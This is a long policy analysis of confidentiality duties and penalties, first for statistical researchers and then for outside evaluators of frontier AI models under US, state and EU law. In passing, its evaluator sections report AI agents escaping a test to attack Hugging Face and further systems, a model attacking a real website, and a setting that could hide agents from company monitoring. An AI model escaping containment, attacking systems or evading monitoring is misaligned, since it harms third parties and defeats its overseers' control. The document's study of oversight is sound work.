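There is some evidence that researchers have little motive to misuse data maliciously. Ritchie and Welpton, in *Addressing the human factor in data access* (2014), report no evidence of this by accredited researchers in fifty years of data access. They explain that academics need data again for their next project, so they have an interest in protecting the system. But they also report regular accidents, and researchers who deliberately broke rules to make their work easier.

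Outsiders sometimes pay for confidential records. *Expanding Access to Research Data* (2005), a report by an expert panel of the US National Research Council, describes how outsiders bribed ten Social Security employees to steal personal details, including mothers' maiden names, that could be used to activate credit cards. Research files rarely contain information that is so easy to sell.

The panel also knew of no disclosure from several detailed survey files that had been public for decades. At the time, users of most American public files faced no criminal penalty for identifying people in them. If penalties were what mainly restrained researchers, one might expect more disclosures from files without them. However, these files had been altered to protect people's identities, and anyone who identified a respondent out of curiosity could easily have kept quiet.

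Unseen breaches are just as hard to rule out. Audits of researchers licensed by the National Center for Education Statistics found careless breaches of the rules but no evidence that anyone had disclosed individual data. Inspectors can find an unlocked cabinet much more easily than a disclosure made in conversation. Green, Ritchie and Tilbrook point out in *Teaching researchers about data protection law* that agencies also have a reason not to publicise the breaches they find.

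The National Research Council recommended that agencies monitor breaches continuously, because without a count nobody can tell whether penalties work. It noted that agencies and researchers had generally resisted such research. Random inspections and anonymous surveys would give a better estimate of how often breaches occur than waiting for reports, and researchers have already used surveys to study plagiarism and fabricated data.

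The figures should look different under each explanation. If leaks are going undetected, more thorough checks should uncover more of them, as happened when Statistics Denmark retrained its checkers. If researchers have little motive to leak, leaks should be rare even where penalties are light, as in Canada. If penalties deter researchers, breaches should fall after a legislature raises the penalties and nothing else changes. The 1976 increase in Title 13's maximum sentence might have been a useful test of this, but there appear to be no counts of breaches from before and after it.

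Deliberate leaks may be too rare for such a test. If one researcher in 2,000 leaked data each year, Britain's 6,400 accredited researchers would produce about three leaks a year, too few to show whether a new penalty had helped. Breaches of procedure are more common and easier to study, but the people who commit them may be quite different from those who leak data deliberately.

### Reassuring people who answer surveys

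Even a penalty that deterred nobody could be useful if it persuaded people to answer surveys honestly. People who are concerned about confidentiality are less likely to respond. After the 2000 US census, researchers asked people whether they thought officials used census answers to find illegal immigrants, keep track of troublemakers or act against respondents. Of those who believed none of these, 86% had posted back their form, compared with 74% of those who believed all three. In 1990, the return rate fell from 78% to 55% as concern rose on a similar scale.

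People who distrust the government may also differ from others in other ways, so these figures don't prove that the worries caused the lower return rates. According to the National Research Council, attitudes to privacy explained only 1.3% of the variation in whether people returned their 1990 census forms, though that still meant a significant number of households for the Census Bureau to visit.

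An assurance of confidentiality may not remove the worry. In *Confidentiality assurances and response*, Eleanor Singer and two colleagues pooled the experiments available by 1995 and found that stronger assurances had no general effect on response. Assurances helped when the questions were sensitive, but only slightly.

Edwards, Roberts and colleagues (2023) report a newer, more favourable estimate in *Methods to increase response to postal and electronic questionnaires*. An assurance of confidentiality raised the odds of a reply by 33%. If half of people would reply without the assurance, about 57% would reply with it. The estimate comes from a single trial, though it included 25,000 people. Enclosing a pen raised the odds by 44%, and offering money raised them by 86%.

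These experiments tested promises of confidentiality in general, and no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of mentioning prison. The National Research Council drafted a model notice telling respondents that researchers who break confidentiality are "subject to fines and prison terms". The notice might reassure a manufacturer who is already worried about competitors, but it might also worry someone who had not thought about leaks. In an experiment connected with the 2000 census, people prompted to think about privacy left more questions blank.

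*Institutional Review Boards' Use and Understanding of Certificates of Confidentiality* surveyed the chairs of American ethics boards about certificates that protect researchers from having to reveal participants' identities in court. Of these chairs, 65% thought the certificates were important for getting people to take part in sensitive studies, and 11% disagreed. These are opinions about a different kind of protection, so they are weak evidence of whether criminal penalties have the same effect.

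Agencies could find out at little expense whether criminal penalties reassure survey respondents by sending half of a sample a notice that mentions prison and the other half a notice that doesn't. Until someone runs this experiment, reassurance is only a plausible benefit of the penalties, and it probably matters most for sensitive questions.

### Custodians and professional standards

Penalties might also make data custodians more willing to share. Ritchie (2014) observes that officials often support research access in principle but put confidentiality first when they work out the details. The National Research Council argued that agencies had less reason to share because the duty to protect respondents fell mainly on them. It wanted the law to extend that duty to anyone who used the data.

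Australian custodians have shared almost no data under the country's 2022 Act, despite its five-year maximum sentence. British custodians share far more, with a maximum of two years. Severe penalties are clearly not enough to get custodians to share data, but the comparison doesn't show that lighter ones help, because the two schemes differ in many other ways.

The panel's other argument was that a penalty expresses a professional standard even if it is hard to enforce. It recommended "meaningful penalties" for wilful misuse of public files, and wanted licences for confidential data to include audits and penalties. Making a breach a criminal offence shows a new doctoral student that confidentiality is more than an office rule. But the standard may weaken if everyone knows that nobody enforces it. The panel also said that laws and penalties could not protect confidentiality without training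 and shared ethical standards.

### Training and trust instead of threats

Felix Ritchie, an economist at the University of the West of England, has argued with several co-authors that threats are the wrong approach for most researchers. In what Ritchie and Welpton call the "policing" model, the agency tells researchers the rules and the penalties, watches them, and assumes they will misbehave if they can. Researchers don't see themselves this way. They become frustrated with controls they don't understand and look for ways around them, which causes the kind of breach the controls were meant to prevent.

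Britain's Office for National Statistics tried the policing approach when it opened a secure environment called the Virtual Microdata Laboratory in 2003. Within a year, the training was clearly antagonising researchers. Staff began to explain why the controls existed and to admit that they could not monitor everyone without making the system unusable. They also told researchers that mistakes were likely, and rewarded those who admitted them. Ritchie and Welpton report that researchers became willing to admit mistakes and occasionally even reported each other for minor ones. The UK Data Service's SecureLab adopted the same approach when it opened in 2011.

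According to the paper, the two facilities cost between a tenth and a third as much to run as comparable ones in other rich countries. That figure comes from conversations with managers, and other differences between the facilities could explain it. There was also no control group of researchers who got the old training. The paper is useful evidence that threats can irritate researchers, but it doesn't show how many breaches the new approach prevented.

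The Safe Researcher Training that British applicants now take follows the same ideas and omits a detailed account of the law and its penalties. Some data custodians object that researchers cannot obey a law they haven't learned. Green and colleagues reply that researchers need to know how to behave safely, and that warnings about jail imply distrust. They also argue that researchers don't find criminal penalties credible, because there are no successful prosecutions to cite and researchers don't think of themselves as criminals. The course instead stresses what researchers could plausibly lose, such as funding, access to data or their reputation.

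This is still deterrence, because SecureLab staff warned researchers that one person's misconduct could cost hundreds of colleagues their access. That is a serious threat to anyone who works in a small field and meets those colleagues at conferences. In the worked example, too, losing access matters far more than prison. The evidence on certainty therefore supports much of what Ritchie and co-authors recommend, but not telling researchers how little monitoring there is, which would probably make a dishonest researcher bolder.

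This argument is strongest for accidents and shortcuts, which seem to be most of the problem. It is weaker for the rare person who wants to sell or publish a file, because training is unlikely to change their mind. The criminal offence is mainly for that person, and agencies can keep it without making it the centre of their training. They should still state the maximum penalty once, in plain terms, because it would be unfair to let people take on criminal liability without knowing it.

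### Honest mistakes and discouraged research

The Virtual Microdata Laboratory provides the best available evidence on whether threats discourage people from reporting mistakes. Researchers there reported their mistakes more readily once staff rewarded them for it, but the change in tone and the promise of lenient treatment came at the same time, so it is unclear which mattered. The criminal penalty stayed in force throughout, which suggests that an agency can get honest reports without repealing the offence if researchers trust it not to refer accidents to prosecutors.

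Group punishment, as in Denmark, could have the opposite effect. An agency that threatens it should make clear that it applies to concealed breaches, and should treat promptly reported ones much more leniently.

There appears to be no study of whether severe penalties deter people from doing legitimate research. They plausibly could, for example if a university's lawyers advised against signing a licence that exposed the whole institution to penalties. In the early 2000s, the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, warned its licensees that a serious violation could cost the researcher, and possibly the entire institution, all current funding from the sponsoring agency.

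The National Research Council attributed an apparent decline in researchers' use of the Census Bureau's data centers to slow reviews, the cost of working away from home and a strict reading of the approval criteria, but did not mention the threat of prison.

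## What binds outside evaluators of AI models today

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, sometimes let outside evaluators test them or inspect their safety measures. Evaluators mostly see the company's own secrets, which it can share without a legal gateway, although privacy law still limits what it may share about its users. Evaluators are therefore bound mainly by contracts, rather than by the oaths and accreditation that bind statistical researchers. Criminal law covers only some of what an evaluator could leak or misuse.

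### What evaluators need, and what a leak would do

Anyone can test a released model by sending it questions, but its safeguards may hide what it could do without them, and by then the public is already using it. Evaluators may therefore need more:

| Access | Why an evaluator wants it | What a leak could do | Who would suffer most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | To find dangerous abilities before release | Tell rivals what is coming, or let a thief use the model early | The company, and the public if the model is dangerous |
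| Version without safeguards | To measure abilities that refusals would hide | Help a stranger plan a cyberattack or build a weapon | The public and national security |
| Reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working on a problem | To tell inability from refusal and look for deception | Let rivals train their own models on the traces | The company |
| Internal documents | To check the company's claims against its records | Reveal methods to rivals and weak points to attackers | The company, and anyone the attackers then harm |
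| Fine-tuning, or training the model further | To bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss | Spread methods for removing safeguards | The public |
| Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | To study the model's workings directly | Let anyone with enough computers run the model and strip out its safeguards | The company, the public and national security |

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to models into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators see only what the model writes. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. A skilled evaluator can use these probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design. White-box access covers all of the model's internal workings and includes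 fine-tuning. A company can offer many white-box tools through a controlled interface while keeping the weights on its own computers, so evaluators rarely need a copy of them.

The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) treats facts about a model's architecture, training, release date and internal incidents as its most sensitive material, above access to unreleased models or hidden reasoning. This order makes sense partly because a company can cancel a stolen password but can't undo a leak of its training methods to a rival.

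METR also had two security incidents in 2026. In March a thief broke into an app that a researcher had put online, stole a key to publicly available models, and used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks. In May attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems. Around the same time, a bug exposed a database that accidentally included outputs from sensitive models. METR believes nobody took sensitive data in either case. Staff had not meant to disclose anything, so an offence of wilful disclosure would not have applied even if the attackers had taken such data.

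### Access by contract

Evaluators mostly depend on developers to invite them. METR lists 15 evaluation reports since March 2023 in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access and free use of the models. It has a strong reason to keep its promises because it will need access again, as an economist will need tax records for the next paper.

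A non-disclosure agreement usually sets an outside evaluator's confidentiality terms. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes such agreements as a way to let trusted experts audit a system without making its secrets public. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss further safeguards for evaluators who work in a company's offices. The company can supply the laptops, have lawyers review notes before evaluators take them out of the building, and require a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less likely to take secrets to a competitor than the company's own engineers, who may be free to join one without waiting.

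An agreement cannot stop a court from demanding the evaluator's records. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on its data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to warn the company of any demand for records, where the law allows, and to ask the court for a protective order. Canadian researchers have much firmer protection, because the *Statistics Act* prevents courts from making them testify about identifiable returns.

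The evaluator then has to turn the agreement into rules that staff can follow. METR's February 2026 account of its confidentiality measures describes six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them that saying they *don't* have access to a model can also reveal information, as can betting on prediction markets.

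METR also tells its staff to base comments about AI companies only on public information. Except in official statements, they should avoid saying, for example, that no company is close to a particular ability. This prevents accidental hints, but some of the best-informed people outside the companies have to stay out of parts of the public debate as a result.

### What evaluators could see and publish

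METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided raw reasoning traces and a version of the model without safeguards. Its legal and communications staff had to approve the public report. METR said it changed no conclusions because of this review, and that both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

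METR's November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max already included the same notice about OpenAI's approval. Sato, who works at METR, listed what was cut from the August 2025 report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and background on an interim report.

OpenAI had more control over an investigation that summer. In July its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. The questions left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and how the behaviour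 had arisen in training. OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, which excluded a later stage when agents compromised more of its own systems.

The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They received more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted. Their private report quoted over 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so they paraphrased some of the others. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.

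Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted looser terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. None had the right to approve the final report, but each could redact its own information, or leave the project without METR disclosing its departure. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor central to its findings.

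A confidentiality agreement does not always prevent evaluators from publishing criticism. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) also read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's five redactions. It considered whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Readers who could not see the redacted passages could still learn whether an outsider thought the redactions were justified.

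In these cases the contracts seem to have affected the scope and detail of the work more than its conclusions. This account comes mainly from METR, which wants the companies to invite it back. The limits on scope are also the hardest for outsiders to judge, because nobody knows what the investigators would have found if they had been allowed to ask about OpenAI's safeguards.

### Trade-secret law in the United States

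An evaluator who breaks a non-disclosure agreement may also commit a federal crime. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1832, people who steal trade secrets, or copy or pass them on without permission, face up to ten years in prison. Information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Model weights and training methods should easily qualify. A finding that a model deceives its users might not, since the company would be hiding it mainly to protect its reputation.

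The prosecutor must also prove that the person knowingly took or disclosed the secret, meant to use it for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. In the spring of 2026, a METR evaluator at Anthropic found that changing one setting could hide AI agents from the company's monitoring. Selling an unfixed flaw like this to a rival would probably be a crime under section 1832. Posting it online in protest would be harder to prosecute, because it is unclear who would gain economically. Leaving a description of it on an unlocked laptop would not be a crime under this section.

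Section 1831 sets a higher maximum sentence of 15 years for someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The section doesn't require an economic motive.

The company can also sue under section 1836, without proving that the evaluator meant anyone to profit. It can sue a later recipient too, such as a rival that knew or should have known that the secret came from someone who had promised to keep it confidential. Trade-secret law therefore fills part of the gap that a contract leaves, but only for information that qualifies as a trade secret and only if the owner acts.

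Section 1833 gives whistleblowers limited immunity. An individual may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or include it in a court filing made under seal. An evaluator who found that a company had lied in a report required by state law could take the evidence to the state's attorney general. The immunity does not cover telling a journalist or warning an official about something dangerous but legal.

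It has two other weaknesses for evaluators. It protects individuals, so an organisation such as METR may not be able to rely on it. It also refers only to liability under trade-secret law, so a company could still argue that the evaluator broke the contract.

### Staff of the government institutes

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Department of Commerce. Its federal employees are bound by the Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of Title 18, which is much closer to a statistical secrecy law. The act bars them from disclosing, without legal authority, what they learn at work about a company's trade secrets, processes or operations. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone stood to gain from the disclosure. The penalty is up to a year in prison, a fine, and removal from the job.

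Section 1905 covers fewer people. It applies to federal officers and employees and a few listed groups, including some private-sector staff on assignment to an agency, but not to ordinary contractors or non-profit evaluators. It also refers to someone "being" an officer or employee and lacks the words "or having been", which bind former census staff for life. A tester who resigned from CAISI and then published a company's methods could argue that the section no longer applied, and a prosecutor might have to use section 1832 and prove an economic motive.

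The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its civil servants must follow the Civil Service Code, which forbids unauthorised disclosure of official information even after they leave. Someone who breaks the code can lose their job, but breaking it is not in itself a crime.

The Official Secrets Act 1989 covers current and former civil servants and government contractors, and makes some disclosures crimes punishable by up to two years in prison. It protects information about defence, intelligence and international relations, and information whose release would be likely to lead to a crime. A working method for getting a model to write malware could fall into that last group, but a company's training schedule almost certainly would not.

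Britain has no general crime of stealing trade secrets. The National Security Act 2023 punishes unauthorised disclosure of a trade secret with up to 14 years in prison, but only if the disclosure is linked to a foreign power. If a member of the Institute's staff gave a company's methods to a British competitor, the company would probably have to rely on a civil claim.

Government testers may also need classified information, for example to judge whether a model's advice on weapons is accurate. Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the United States does not yet have the clearances and data-sharing arrangements to use classified expertise in model evaluations. Any secrecy duty for this work would have to cover the government's secrets as well as the company's.

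### What current duties miss

Contracts already protect ordinary commercial secrets fairly well. They can define what is confidential, forbid particular uses, specify who reviews a report, and let the company cut off access immediately. The company knows what it could lose and has the money to sue. An evaluator that depends on invitations also has much more to fear from losing them than from prosecution.

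A non-disclosure agreement works badly when the main harm falls on other people. If a login to a model without safeguards leaked and a stranger used it to attack a hospital, the hospital would have no rights under the agreement. The company might prefer a quiet settlement to a public lawsuit about how its model helped the attacker. Even if the company sued, a small non-profit evaluator couldn't pay for the damage.

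Current criminal law also leaves out several kinds of conduct:

- **Careless leaks.** Section 1832 doesn't apply to an evaluator who exposes a login or database by mistake, however dangerous the result.
- Leaks without an economic motive are doubtful under section 1832, even if they are deliberate and the information could help someone build a weapon.
- **Misuse without disclosure.** In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by obtaining information they are entitled to see for an improper purpose. An evaluator who had legitimate access to an unguarded model and asked it to write malware out of curiosity would probably break only the contract.
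- A stranger who receives dangerous but commercially worthless information, such as a method for getting round safeguards, may owe no duty to anyone.

Outside evaluators can cause harm without leaking anything. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured test at Irregular, an outside security firm, had let a model attack a real website (Willison, 2026). A duty of secrecy would not prevent that, but rules on how evaluators run their tests might.

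Evaluators also lack a clear right to warn people. If an evaluator learns from confidential material that a model is about to become dangerous, but the company has broken no law, section 1833 doesn't protect a report to the government. Under terms like those for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company could also stop the evaluator from publishing the warning. A new criminal penalty for disclosure would make this worse unless it included an exception for such reports.

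## Laws and bills that register or license AI evaluators

Legislators have started to give AI evaluators official status. The American measures mostly register or license organisations, and leave developers to set the confidentiality terms. Neither California nor Illinois, the two states that have legislated, requires evaluators to take an oath or makes it a crime to leak what they saw. EU law binds the experts themselves to confidentiality, but leaves any punishment to other laws.

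Suppose an evaluator discovers a prompt that gets a model to help design a weapon, and posts it online to protest the company's safety record. This would breach the evaluator's contract but might not be a federal crime. A law that gives evaluators a special status could close this gap, but most measures so far do not.

### California's register and its higher tier

Two linked California laws took their final form on September 9, 2026. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. SB 813 creates a higher status, the independent verification organisation (IVO), for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

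As enacted, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering, starting January 1, 2029. A covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. A voluntary test of an unreleased model, like most of METR's work, probably does not count.

Registration resembles a trade directory listing more than British accreditation. The auditor pays a fee and supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and its operating procedure. The law requires no examination and does not expressly allow the agency to reject unskilled applicants. Auditors are responsible for ensuring that their staff are competent, and the agency must tell the public that registration is not an endorsement.

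AB 1405 originally barred auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without written permission, except in listed cases, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version. The exceptions included subpoenas, official inquiries and consultations with other enrolled auditors, and they closely resemble those in California's confidentiality rule for accountants. The secrecy duty required no oath from an auditor's staff and had no penalty of its own.

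The legislature dropped the clause before passing the bill, for reasons that are unclear. A coalition of industry groups had objected to a different part, the protection for whistleblowers at auditing firms, which the legislature kept. It protects employees who report that their firm is breaking the auditing law, but does not mention employees who report that a client's model is dangerous.

Without the clause, an auditor's duty of secrecy depends on their profession. Licensed accountants must follow a professional code that protects client information, and the California Board of Accountancy can discipline them. An accountant who posted the dangerous prompt could lose the right to practise, while a computer scientist who did the same would have broken only the contract. The agency could narrow this difference by adopting further standards of professional conduct for registered auditors, which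 AB 1405 lets it do.

The penalty for breaking AB 1405 is removal from the register, after a warning and a chance to correct the violation, and referral to the state's attorney general or another enforcement body. The law now contains no duty of confidentiality, so a leak might not break it. The auditor's report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it must consider an applicant's technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. It must also write suspension procedures that take account of "lapses in cybersecurity". The version of the bill described in July by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) did not list that ground. An IVO that left a database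 exposed could lose its status on this ground, but the careless employee would face no penalty under the law.

Neither law gives evaluators a right of access. SB 813 expressly lets developers operate in the state without engaging an IVO or undergoing an audit. An early version would have created a legal presumption that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care. The final law merely makes an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit, so developers have less reason to hire an IVO.

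IVOs must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any changes in their funding. They may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the original for five years.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has followed the Act's rules on managing and disclosing catastrophic risks. When DLA Piper (2026) reviewed the Act in July, no other American AI law required third-party audits.

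The state does not license these auditors. The developer chooses the auditor, who must be competent and have no financial interest in the company. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result.

Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including the full versions of documents the company has published with redactions. This will help them check the company's paperwork, but it may not entitle them to test a model, especially one without safeguards.

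The developer sets the secrecy rules and may restrict note-taking and copying, make auditors read documents on its premises, and impose confidentiality requirements. This resembles a non-disclosure agreement, except that the auditor now has a legal right to see the material. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones. A leak by an auditor would presumably not be a violation, since the audit provisions themselves impose no secrecy duty.

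Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer chooses the redactions, within limits similar to California's, and sends the same redacted copy to the state. The report must name everyone who worked on the audit, which at least leaves a record of who saw the material.

DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The Act nevertheless exempts any unredacted reports that officials hold from the state's freedom-of-information law. The audit provisions also give auditors no way to challenge a redaction they think hides a serious problem.

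### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives with Democrat Lori Trahan among the sponsors. The House sent it to committee on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to have a yearly outside audit on terms very close to those in Illinois. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would assess whether the company was keeping catastrophic risks acceptably low, and report at least every six months.

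A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. Applicants would have to describe their methods, name their subcontractors, list their staff's qualifications and show that they were independent of the AI industry. An IVO would lose its licence if, for example, models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

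Section 5 would give IVOs much stronger rights of access than either state does. A developer would have to provide unredacted records, systems and access to its staff on request, or face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limits on its access. This would prevent a company from quietly narrowing an investigation, as OpenAI could when it agreed the questions for the Hugging Face inquiry.

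Section 5 imposes no secrecy duty on individual evaluators, requires no oath and creates no offence of disclosure. The lead assessor must sign each report to certify that it is accurate and that the organisation has no conflicts of interest, but the certificate doesn't cover confidentiality. The bill sets a prison term of up to ten years only for people who wilfully violate a government order suspending or restricting a dangerous model.

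The developer would again decide whether to require secrecy. It could impose "reasonable security protocols and confidentiality requirements" on the IVO, and subcontractors would have to accept the same terms. The terms would have to be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information.

That limit could exclude the dangerous prompt, which has little commercial value. For the simpler yearly audits, the bill lets developers impose secrecy to protect cybersecurity, national security and public safety as well. Section 5 omits those grounds, even though IVOs would see more sensitive material. This looks like a drafting mistake, because a developer could have less power to stop an IVO from spreading a weapons method than to stop an ordinary auditor.

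The Commerce Department could fill part of the gap by requiring each evaluator to sign a promise of secrecy as a condition of the IVO's licence. It could not make breaking that promise a crime by regulation unless Congress had attached a penalty. Federal law already punishes knowingly lying to the government with up to five years in prison, so an evaluator would risk far more by falsifying a report than by leaking one.

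### What the government and the public would see

An IVO would send its full report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The department would have to set up a secure way to submit reports and a process for protecting trade secrets, but the bill leaves the details to regulations. The bill expressly limits access to safety incident reports to officials who need to see them, but has no such rule for IVO reports.

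The developer would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Permitted reasons for redaction include trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and privacy, and the developer would have to explain each kind of redaction in the public version. The Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general could request a review of any redaction they thought went too far. The Under Secretary could read the original and would have to decide within 30 days. Illinois has no comparable check. The bill does not specify whether an IVO could publish its own findings if it disagreed with the developer's version.

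The bill would also exempt IVO reports and supporting material from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. Otherwise, a competitor might try to obtain a report by filing a request, although the Act already exempts many trade secrets.

The exemption has two gaps. It covers material disclosed to the Under Secretary, but not the unredacted report and supporting material that the attorney general could also demand. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive IVO reports, and a federal exemption would not stop someone from requesting their copies under state law. The regulations could reduce this risk by limiting states to redacted reports.

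### Immunity and the duty to warn

Section 5 would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over losses caused when a catastrophic risk from a model it assessed materialises. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the person suing would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

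The immunity is presumably meant to protect evaluators who miss a danger despite doing competent work. Small non-profits might not apply for licences if one oversight could bankrupt them. But the wording may also protect an IVO that causes the danger. Suppose an IVO carelessly exposed a login for a model without safeguards, and an attacker used the model to kill 60 people. The victims' families probably couldn't sue the IVO, although the immunity might not apply if the attacker had killed five people.

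The immunity covers only the IVO, so an employee who exposed the login might have to defend a lawsuit from which the IVO was protected. It also covers only claims for loss, so it would not prevent a prosecution or the developer's claim for ordinary breach of contract.

The bill would do more to help evaluators who want to warn the government. An IVO that decided a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A developer's confidentiality terms should not prevent the referral, because a private contract cannot override a statutory duty.

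The duty belongs to the organisation, however. If a junior evaluator thought a model was about to become dangerous and the managers disagreed, section 5 would give the evaluator no right to go to the Secretary independently. Section 5 also sets no specific penalty for an IVO that fails to refer a risk, apart from the possible loss of its licence.

### The proposals that followed

Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act. In December 2026, the newsletter Transformer compared the revised bill with two newer proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by December 4.

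The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits, which would probably have ended the Illinois scheme. California's rules might have survived because they apply to auditors. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, had limited its ban on state laws to three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July text set no time limit.

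The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It seems to have developed from an outline that three members of Congress announced on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

If those evaluators were federal employees, the Trade Secrets Act would apply to them, as it does to staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, even if the draft did not mention secrecy. Federal employees also swear an oath to support the Constitution and do their jobs faithfully, but it doesn't mention secrecy. The Trade Secrets Act generally would not cover contractors, so whether a leak was a crime would depend on whether the government employed the evaluators or hired a firm.

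Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give them a strong reason to cooperate with evaluators. Federal employees who reviewed applications would be under the same secrecy law.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's account of the confidential text, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The FRONTIER Act also sets a 72-hour deadline, but it starts when the IVO decides that the risk exists. An evaluator who decided this in the first week of a two-month assessment would have to report the risk within 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act, but could apparently wait until the assessment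 ended under Anthropic's draft.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. However, the policy framework behind the draft is more precise about confidentiality than the July FRONTIER text. In a passage quoted by the California Assembly committee, the framework proposes that evaluators have a duty not to copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but otherwise generally be free to publish, including criticism of the developer. This would protect evaluators better than the terms METR accepted for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI approve the report. The quoted passage does not propose a penalty for breaking the duty.

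### Appointed experts under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission test models and appoint outside experts to do the work. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, or if the developer's documents don't show whether it has complied with the law. Anyone appointed must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers.

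The Commission can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, and can ask for source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission was due to start imposing these fines only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how developers respond.

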